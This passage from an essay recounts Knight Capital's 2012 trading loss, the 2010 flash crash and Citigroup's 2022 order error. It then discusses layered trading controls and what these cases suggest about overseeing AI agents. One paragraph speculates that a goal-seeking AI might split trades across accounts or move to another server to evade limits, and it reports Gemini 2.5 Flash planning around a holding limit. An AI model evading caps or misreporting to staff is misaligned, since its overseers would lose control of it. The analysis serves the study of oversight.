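Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the share counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so they could use it for another application. They didn't test whether Power Peg still worked afterwards. Power Peg no longer counted shares correctly, but this did no harm while nobody ran it.

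In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The SEC had approved it on July 3, and it would start on August 1. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order. A "yes" assigned the order to the new program on servers with the new code, but it still started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

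Starting July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

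After the market opened, seven servers handled the new program's orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. The SEC didn't publish the code, but its description matches a simple loop. With the counter working, the loop looks like this:

```
filled = 0
while filled < shares_ordered:
    send_child_order()
    filled = filled + shares_just_traded
```

After the change in 2005, it amounted to this:

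```
filled = 0
while filled < shares_ordered:
    send_child_order()
```

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares and each child order buys 100. The working loop sends three child orders and ends. In the broken loop, `filled` stays at zero, so the loop never ends and the program keeps buying. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

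The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back.

These two positions nearly offset each other. If the whole market had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost about $35 million on the shares it held and gained about $31.5 million on those it had sold short. The $460 million loss, about 7% of the combined positions, must therefore have come mostly from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. It was buying at prices its own orders had pushed up and selling at prices they had pushed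 down. Knight sold the positions to Goldman Sachs at a large discount to get rid of them quickly, according to MoneyWeek's *The reign of the machines*.

### Limits that nothing enforced

Knight did have controls, but none of them could stop SMARS.

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached SMARS | The customers' orders were valid, and the error arose inside SMARS |
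| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It limited the price rather than the number of orders, and didn't cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these 212 had |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders still waiting in the market |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | No automatic control enforced it |
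| PMON, the main risk monitor | It showed positions after the trades and couldn't block new ones |

The unmatched trades went into what Knight called the 33 Account. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second that morning, so it would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. If the limit had blocked new orders and Knight had lost the same 7% on its positions, the accident would have cost about $140,000. Even if the block had taken ten seconds to work, the loss would have been under $2 million. A hard limit could also have occasionally stopped legitimate trading, because the account held trades from several sources.

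Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened. But PMON sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged during heavy trading, which made its figures inaccurate. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it left test data in a market-making system after a weekend exercise. The system quoted prices from that data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC, it didn't check whether its controls would stop mistaken orders from other systems.

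Knight's formal reviews had the same weakness. The market access rule requires brokers to control the risks of their direct connection to exchanges. Knight's staff assessed compliance mainly by listing the firm's controls and confirming that they worked as intended, and didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive's yearly certification had become largely a formality. The one he signed in March 2012 should have stated that the controls complied with the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice the difference.

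### The repair that made it worse

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. They guessed that the new software was causing it and removed that software from the seven servers where it was working.

| | Seven servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | Old code, no flagged orders, no harm | Old code, no flagged orders, no harm |
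| At the open on August 1 | New code, flagged orders handled correctly | Old code, flagged orders start Power Peg |
| After staff removed the new code | Old code, flagged orders start Power Peg | Old code, flagged orders start Power Peg |

The old version had run for years without trouble only because nobody was sending flagged orders. When Knight removed the upgrade, the old code came back but flagged orders kept arriving, so Power Peg could now run on all eight servers. The trouble ended when staff found the old code and switched it off, according to the London Review of Books' *Be Grateful for Drizzle*.

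The engineer in Kitchen Soap defends the staff's decision to go back to the last working version as a normal response to trouble after an upgrade. He says the 97 emails look important only in hindsight, because engineers constantly receive automatic messages that turn out to mean nothing. He also objects to the SEC's argument that a simple double-check could have averted the accident, because that argument describes events that didn't happen and doesn't explain why people acted as they did.

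He is persuasive about the technician, the emails and the attempted repair, but less so about the missing automatic limit. Knight could have seen the need to limit what SMARS could buy without foreseeing the Power Peg bug, because the loss in 2011 had already shown that a faulty program could send bad prices to the market. The SEC also found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they spent the 45 minutes trying to diagnose the fault when they could have disconnected the system first.

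### Was a human too slow to include?

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* attributes the accident to fast trading firms being unable to keep many people in the loop. That is right about individual orders, since nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second. But Knight also had senior staff watching from outside the loop. They noticed the problem at once but had no quick way to stop it.

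The missing safeguards would have slowed trading little or not at all. A second technician could have checked the servers days before the program began, and retesting Power Peg in 2005 would not have delayed any orders. The SEC also found that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check needs one addition and one comparison per order, or about 8 nanoseconds on the illustrative chip from the section on speed. SMARS traded an average of 1.9 million shares for each customer order, so even a rule that halted it after ten times the customer's quantity would have caught the fault almost immediately. A separate program could also have monitored the completed trades and cut the connection without delaying any order.

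Evidence from other firms supports Branwen's argument better. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 brokers, trading firms, exchanges and technology suppliers. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012). Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. One firm had two, and the second came from a bug introduced while fixing the first.

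A former trader told the London Review of Books about a similar accident at another firm. A colleague had swapped a plus and a minus sign, and the program kept doubling its positions. After 52 seconds he realised what was happening and pressed a red button. By then the firm had lost $3 million, and the trader's manager calculated that another 20 seconds would have bankrupted it. The firm had removed an automatic check that would have caught the error sooner, as part of a "war on latency". This is one anonymous person's recollection, but it fits what the Chicago researchers heard.

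In that case, competition led to the removal of an automatic limit rather than a person. Firms can have a financial reason to take such risks. Suppose a check costs a firm $20,000 a day in lost races, or $5 million over 250 trading days. Without the check, the firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $460 million, an average cost of $4.6 million a year. Removing the check therefore gains the firm $400,000 a year on average, and in 99 years out of 100 it looks $5 million better off than a rival that kept the check. Knight's missing controls would have cost much less than this, so its accident is weak evidence that competition makes safety unaffordable.

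The firm with the red button also shows how useful a person outside the loop can be. At Knight's average rate of loss, stopping SMARS after 52 seconds would have limited the loss to about $9 million.

### Harm without a goal

Power Peg had no profit objective, and it didn't predict the results of its orders. A technologist quoted in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which has no stop function and so keeps fetching water until the place floods.

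It also fits neither side of Branwen's distinction between tools and agents, since it acted without working out which action was best. It could only send orders, which limited the kind of harm it could do, but the amount of harm depended on the counter and on limits that Knight hadn't connected. Even if bounded systems are enough to win in trading, that doesn't make them safe.

However, the accident provides little evidence about systems that resist correction, because Power Peg did nothing to avoid being switched off. Knight's monitor displayed its trades, though late, and an automatic email had named the faulty function. The attempted repair failed because staff had misdiagnosed the problem, and the program would have behaved the same way whatever they believed. Once they found the old code, they were able to switch it off.

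A system that pursued a goal and could predict that people would stop it might spread its trades over several accounts to keep each account under its limit, or move its orders to another server when staff disconnected the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something much milder in Nof1's trial when it issued a new plan to get around a limit on holding. Almost any enforced cap would have worked against Power Peg, but a cap on a system that looks for gaps would also have to be one the system couldn't change, and staff couldn't rely on the system's own reports.

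The two kinds of failure can look alike from the outside. Many of the SMARS orders on August 1 were short sales that Knight didn't mark as short, though the rules require it. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that the false labels were anything but part of the same software failure, but in a capable agent they might suggest that it was hiding something.

### What became of Knight

According to MoneyWeek, regulators cancelled the trades in only six stocks because rules adopted after the 2010 flash crash limited their power to undo trades. On August 2, Knight put its loss at $440 million, and Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times that its capital had been "severely impacted". An analyst's estimate in Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* put the pre-tax loss at about 30% of shareholders' equity. Three large retail brokers, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, temporarily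 stopped sending orders to Knight.

Within a week, six companies, including TD Ameritrade and the high-frequency trading firm Getco, had invested $400 million in Knight. They received preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each, compared with a price of about $10 before the accident. This gave them about 73% of Knight, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*, and left existing shareholders with roughly a quarter.

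Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for 2012 reported a loss before tax of $537 million, after a profit of $187 million in 2011. Revenue from market making fell from $704 million to $61 million, a larger drop than the accident alone can explain. In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco to form KCG Holdings. That October, in its first case under the market access rule, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what Knight had lost in the 45 minutes, and required the firm to have an independent consultant review its controls.

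## What did the 2010 flash crash show about many algorithms acting together?

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, is harder to explain than the Knight failure. At Knight, one program malfunctioned and an enforced cap would have stopped it, but the programs at the centre of the official account of the flash crash worked as designed. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in market value. Most of that value came back within the hour.

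### Thirty-six minutes

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index and trades only on the Chicago exchange CME. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day.

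Shares had already been falling on fears about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further falls. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
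|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls about 5% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined holding changes by about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders are left in the book, under 1% of that morning's level, and the exchange's software halts trading for five seconds |
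| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it started |

CME's software halted trading automatically when a chain of stop orders threatened to move the E-mini more than six index points. Many investors leave these orders, which sell once the price drops to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. During the five-second halt, traders could add or cancel orders but not trade, and then an auction set a new starting price.

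Individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Arbitrageurs had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, and many market makers in shares then stopped quoting. Some left only placeholder bids, at prices like one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to Lee, Cheng and Koh in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?* Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

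### How a 9% rule can feed on itself

In the official account, high-frequency firms bought some of the fund's contracts and then tried to sell them. With few other buyers, they sold largely to one another, which the regulators called "hot potato" trading. These trades added to the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose trading among fast firms doubles the volume every minute, while buyers who want to keep the contracts will take at most 1,500 a minute.

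| Minute | Volume in the minute before | The program sells | Total left with short-term traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 7,200 | 8,100 |

The number of willing buyers stays the same, but by the fourth minute the program is selling eight times as fast as at the start. The price must fall until someone is willing to hold the 8,100 extra contracts.

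The loop has a threshold. If B is the volume from everyone else and each contract the program sells goes through m trades within the minute, counting the first sale, then

next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × m × this minute's volume

Volume settles at about 1.8 times B when m is 5 and at 10 times B when m is 10. When m is above roughly 11, volume never settles. For the loop alone to double volume every minute, m would have to be about 22, so each holder would keep a contract for less than three seconds. That may describe the last seconds before the halt, but it seems too fast for the whole 13 minutes. Some of the extra volume probably came from traders reacting to the falling price.

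Even so, tying the sales to volume made them faster. At the average volume of the previous three days, the program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but on May 6 it took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of that size, the same fund combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. The fixed schedule of Almgren and Chriss would also have broken the loop, because it sets each minute's sales in advance.

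### What the account records show

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses trading records that outsiders don't get. They cover regular trades in the E-mini on May 6 and the three days before it, and show the accounts on both sides of each trade, the time to the nearest second, and which side's order had been waiting in the book. More than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash.

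Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts by behaviour. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three earlier days and keep its holdings small compared with its trading, both during the day and at the close. An account that traded 100 contracts could finish the day holding no more than about five. In the paper's 2014 version, 195 accounts qualified. The paper classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers. This definition doesn't measure speed directly, but the 16 accounts did about a third of all trading by volume on ordinary days.

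During the fall, investors who were building up short positions sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought, while investors building up long positions took only about 49,700. The difference of roughly 34,000 contracts was close to the 35,000 that the fund's program had sold by then. The fast traders couldn't absorb it, since together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Traders with longer horizons bought most of it, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

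Kirilenko and colleagues judged that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but, as they put it in the 2014 version of their paper, "contributed to it by demanding immediacy". A trader demands immediacy by accepting a waiting order instead of posting one and waiting. Suppose only 100 contracts' worth of buy orders remain at 1,000.00. A fast firm sells 100 contracts to those buyers and offers to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If the price keeps falling and the firm buys the contracts back at 999.75, it makes $1,250, while a slower market maker who was bidding 1,000.00 has bought just before the drop. This strategy makes an ordinary price move happen a few milliseconds sooner, but in a market that is already falling, it can make market makers less willing to stay.

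The records support part of this. On the three ordinary days, fast traders made 34% of immediate sales overall, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. On May 6, the day of the crash, their share of those last contracts fell to 39%, while other opportunistic traders' share rose. That lower share makes it hard to say how much fast traders' habit of selling just before price drops added to the fall.

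The 2017 journal version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, instead emphasizes that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling didn't change as prices fell, while the market makers' pattern did. The two versions are compatible, because a trading pattern that does little harm on a calm day could do more in a panic. But the later version gives less support for blaming high-frequency trading.

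Outside researchers can't easily check these results because the data are confidential and the CFTC closed off academic access after the paper's first version came out. The official report drew on that version, so its agreement with the paper isn't independent confirmation. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, gives the same account of the feedback between hot-potato volume and the 9% rule, but he also co-wrote the original paper.

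### Who else might have caused it

Within days of the official report, a blog post, *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, called the feedback between the fund and the fast traders "pure speculation" and asked for simulations to demonstrate it. The post also pointed out that firms desperate to pass on their contracts shouldn't have ended those 14 seconds with 200 more than they started with. I think the speculation charge is fair to the extent that the timing is consistent with feedback but doesn't prove it.

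CME Group (2010) objected to blaming the fund's sale, which it described as a genuine hedge that made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while it was running. Those figures are a weak defence because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands. If fast firms pass one contract around ten times, volume rises by ten, but only one buyer needs to keep it. The program's share of net selling by long-term sellers during the fall was about 42%.

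Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data company Nanex, blamed a trader other than the fund. He told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that this trader bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of buy orders and generating more data than other systems could handle. Nanex also argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trading, found that half its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available. This weakens Nanex's defence of the fund, though a sudden sale of 3,000 contracts could still have made the crash worse.

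David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked at the hours before the fund started selling. A one-sided flow of orders can warn market makers that they are trading with better-informed people, and the three call this order-flow toxicity. To measure it, they cut the day into buckets with equal numbers of contracts and calculated

toxicity = average of |contracts bought − contracts sold| / bucket size

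where "bought" and "sold" refer to the side that traded immediately. If a bucket of 10,000 has 5,200 bought and 4,800 sold, its value is 0.04. If it has 2,000 bought and 8,000 sold, the value is 0.6. They found abnormally high toxicity well before 2:32, which suggests that market makers were already losing money and pulling back, and that the fund sold into a market close to breaking. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later disputed this. In their calculations the measure peaked after the crash, and it mostly reflected how much trading was going on.

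In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. They alleged that on May 6, 2010, his program kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million in the E-mini book for more than two hours, moving them whenever the price came close. The orders made up 20% to 29% of the book's sell orders.

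If an order book has bids for 1,000 contracts and offers to sell 1,000, adding 400 fake sell offers makes the contracts for sale appear to outnumber those wanted by seven to five. Programs that forecast prices from this imbalance may then sell or lower their bids.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. His plea doesn't establish how much he contributed to the crash. His program stopped at about 2:40, some five minutes before the low, and he had used similar methods on other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined order-book data and concluded that market conditions and the way the fund sold were enough to explain the event, and that there was no good evidence that spoofing caused it. Prosecutors claimed only that he had contributed. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues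 used couldn't show whether his spoofing played a part, because they contain only orders that traded.

Most of these explanations can be true together. A nervous market with few buyers, a large seller with no price limit, fast traders who would hold only small positions, and a spoofer distorting the order book would each make the others' effects worse. It is still uncertain how much each contributed, but the fund's sale is the hardest to leave out.

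### Programs that kept to their limits

Apart from the spoofing, each rule made sense on its own. Selling a small share of a busy market's trading volume normally moves the price very little. Fast firms keep small holdings because large ones are risky, and investors use stop orders to limit their losses. Together these rules produced a fall that none of the people who wrote them wanted, and it hurt the fund too, because the fund was selling into the collapse. The same thing had happened more slowly in August 2007, when one fund's sales apparently forced others to sell.

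The main difference from Knight is that limits on each program would not have prevented the crash. The 16 fast accounts stayed within their usual holdings throughout. Those limits protected the firms, but they also meant that none of them would keep a contract for long. If every firm had been willing to hold ten times as much, the group could have absorbed the 34,000 contracts, at a much greater risk to itself. Prices steadied just after a limit on the whole market, the five-second halt. We can't be sure that the halt caused the recovery, since buyers might have arrived anyway at those prices.

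Ordinary backtesting would probably also have missed the problem, because recorded volume doesn't respond to the program, so a 9% rule looks harmless. Lee and colleagues instead simulated a market whose traders react to one another, with market makers, trend-following programs and investors who bid more or less at random. In their earlier experiments, the market broke down once trend followers passed a threshold between 60% and 80% of participants, because nearly all the orders were then on one side.

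A simulation study of the crash found no direct link to high-frequency trading as such. It attributed the crash to strategies that react alike to the same signals, and to safety rules that worked against each other. For example, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, automated orders could go to other exchanges with even fewer buyers. The simulated prices resemble the real ones from that afternoon, which shows that this mechanism could produce such a crash, though other mechanisms might produce similar prices.

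Flash events have continued since, with different causes. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds dropped and rebounded within about 12 minutes, and official investigators found no single cause. On August 24, 2015, wild price swings at the opening triggered more than a thousand trading halts in US shares and funds. In October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes during the quiet early hours of Asian trading. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of sales went through and European share prices briefly fell. The Citigroup case is closer to Knight's than to the flash crash because it began with one firm's mistake.

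### The crash as evidence about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of advanced AI. He calls it a digression, since the programs weren't sophisticated and the danger was of a different kind from the one that concerns him, but he still draws lessons from it. Simple parts can interact in complicated and unexpected ways. A program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it stops being true, in this case the assumption that high volume means plenty of buyers. Automation also helped end the crash, through a trading halt that no person could have ordered in time.

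Bostrom's point about volume depends on the disputed feedback loop. A more modest version holds without it, because the program kept selling while the price collapsed and had no instructions to do otherwise.

A participant in the online discussion of Drexler's model went much further, suggesting that the crash was evidence for opaque, unsupervised AIs with broad goals. "Opaque" fits fairly well, given how long experts have argued about the causes. "Unsupervised" is partly right. No person approved individual orders, but people chose the 9% rule and left out a price limit. Somebody at the fund could also have stopped the sale during the roughly 20 minutes it lasted, although the last seconds before the halt were too fast for anyone to intervene.

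The programs had narrow goals. The fund's program had to sell a fixed number of contracts and then stop. The fast traders mostly bought and sold one contract within minutes and returned to holding almost nothing. If anything, these narrow goals contributed to the crash, because no program was assigned to check whether the price made sense. The E-mini records don't support the view that high-frequency traders helped prices recover quickly. Those firms reduced their holdings as the price rose, while longer-term investors and opportunistic traders did the buying.

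*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and many colleagues, lists "destabilising dynamics" among the reasons that groups of AI systems can fail even when each one works, and treats the flash crash as a feedback loop of this kind. This is a better use of the crash because it needs no claim about the programs' goals.

The crash is only indirect evidence about language-model agents, because the programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. An agent that reasons about its situation might notice that a price is absurd and stop selling, or it might guess that others are about to sell and try to sell first. Much would depend on how different the agents were from one another. The E-mini recovered because traders with other methods and longer horizons thought it was cheap, and long-term buyers bought a net total of about 110,000 contracts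 as the price rose. If most agents ran on the same few models, there might be fewer traders who disagreed with the rest about the price.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses how closely a market of AI agents should connect to the human economy, since a failure in one could spread to the other. The flash crash spread through a connection of this kind. Arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis and sold shares, which usefully kept the two prices in line but also spread a shortage of buyers in one Chicago contract to hundreds of securities within minutes.

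## How do people supervise systems that trade faster than they can react?

Fast programs can do a lot of damage before a person reacts, as they did at Knight and in the flash crash, so firms and regulators make as many decisions as possible in advance.

People can supervise a fast program by approving each action, or by setting limits beforehand, letting other software enforce them, and watching for breaches. High-frequency firms rely on limits and monitoring, while some slower desks also approve orders. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), many firms rely on human intervention to control trading and may require a trader to authorise orders before they go to an exchange.

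### Limits from the inside out

Suppose the market maker's program from the earlier sections develops a fault. The firm caps the program's holding at 2,000 shares and its daily loss at $500, and the best prices are still $10.00 and $10.02.

If the program sends an order for 100,000 shares instead of 100, a check on order size blocks it. If it offers shares at $1.02 instead of $10.02, the order is blocked by a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price. If it keeps buying 100 shares at a time because its count of shares is wrong, each order passes both checks, and only the position cap stops it. The position cap must therefore keep its own count, separate from the program's. If the program repeatedly buys 100 shares at $10.02 and sells them at $10.00, it never holds more than 100 extra shares, so the position cap doesn't stop it. It loses $2 each time and reaches the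 $500 loss cap after 250 rounds.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, requires controls like these under EU law. It also requires a throttle on repeated trades, which switches a system off after a set number of repeats until a designated person turns it back on. A throttle set at 50 rounds would limit the loss from the last fault to $100.

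The table combines RTS 6's rules for firms and brokers with the US rules for stock exchanges.

| Layer | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on each order | A price, value or size outside preset bounds, or too many messages | Before the order leaves the firm | A designated person, for a specific trade, after risk staff have verified it |
| Position and loss limits | An order that would exceed the position limit, or losses that reach the cap | Before the order for positions, just after the trade for losses | Staff with authority to change the limit |
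| Kill switch | Usually a person's decision | Cancels waiting orders at once, but only after somebody notices the fault | The staff who control it |
| Broker's checks | A client's order that exceeds the broker's limits | Before the order reaches the exchange | Only the broker |
| Price bands | A price too far from the recent average | Blocks trades outside the band at once, and pauses the share after 15 seconds at its edge | No trader |
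| Market-wide halt | A 7% fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | At once | No trader |

A kill switch doesn't undo trades. If staff stop the program while it holds 1,950 shares, they still have to decide whether to sell them and how quickly. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down a system without disrupting the market, but this is hard to guarantee when many firms stop together, as market makers did in 2010.

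Trading firms that reach an exchange through a broker's connection are subject to the broker's checks as well as their own. Under RTS 6, the broker must keep its checks separate from the client's, and only the broker may change them. A client that loosens its own limits to trade faster therefore can't loosen the broker's.

US exchanges adopted price bands after the flash crash. For most large companies' shares, nobody may trade at a price more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes, though the bands widen near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. A market-wide halt also stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, unless the threshold is reached at or after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

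### What the law requires

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). These brokers' controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that appear mistaken because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. The rule also ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send orders under the broker's name without any checks.

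The broker must generally control the checks itself. SEC staff later said a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

RTS 6 is more detailed. Before a firm launches an algorithm, it must test it away from the live market, set limits on its orders and positions, and have a designated person authorise it. The firm must record who made and who approved each material change, which would make changes like those alleged at Two Sigma harder to hide. Once a year it must test its systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months. It must also be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, and to identify the algorithm and the person or desk behind each order.

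While the algorithm runs, both its trader and an independent risk team must watch it, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. Knight's router made about 7,500 trades every five seconds, so the limits on orders have to contain the damage until someone can respond.

ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing explains how to apply the existing rules. It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. Under the briefing, firms should apply size limits to a customer's whole order as well as to the pieces, and check that the pieces don't add up to more than the whole. That check targets the kind of loop that ruined Knight. In 2025 ESMA also proposed a new standard that would require trading venues to have circuit breakers, such as halts or price collars, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

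### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the basket.

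| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader approved the basket three times. A missing data feed had made the system use a price of −1, so the first screen showed a value of −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. The second listed 711 warnings but displayed only 18 at a time, and the trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down. The trader then clicked "OK" on the third, which gave the correct remaining value of about $196 billion.

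Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. This is strong evidence against relying on human approval as the main safeguard, even on a desk that trades slowly enough for people to approve orders. Approval works only if people understand what they are approving, and a list of 711 warnings doesn't help them do that.

The automatic controls also had gaps. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket, but the London desk had none. According to the FCA, the New York limit would have cancelled the entire basket.

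The execution algorithm spread its sales over the day, which gave people time to act. After about ten minutes, the trader saw an unexpected position in a risk system and went looking for the error. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. If the program had sent all its orders at once, little would have been left to cancel. Limiting the rate of trading can therefore make a fast system slow enough for a person to supervise.

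The monitoring staff did worse. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it phoned around to find out why the market was falling but didn't escalate the alerts. A second team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. An index of European shares briefly fell just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

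The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. It also describes an earlier accident in which a limit worked but people mishandled the result. In May 2018, the firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and bought 2 million shares before the close with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

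The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a lawyer who advised it.

### What supervisors found elsewhere

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders, and many ran them on internal servers that orders couldn't bypass. Firms also introduced algorithms slowly, some with small pilot trades. The weaknesses were mostly in testing and oversight. Some firms simulated too few market conditions, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. ESMA's 2024 review of European firms was less favourable. It found that most had built in such checks, but that their practices were "not always robust".

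The FCA based its findings on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. This evidence is better at showing that a control exists than that it would stop a bad order, and it may not reveal a missing control. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that later sent the mistaken basket and rated their overall effectiveness at 79%, which matches the share they judged well designed (15 of 19). If that is how they calculated the score, a missing limit wouldn't have lowered it.

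### When a halt speeds up the selling

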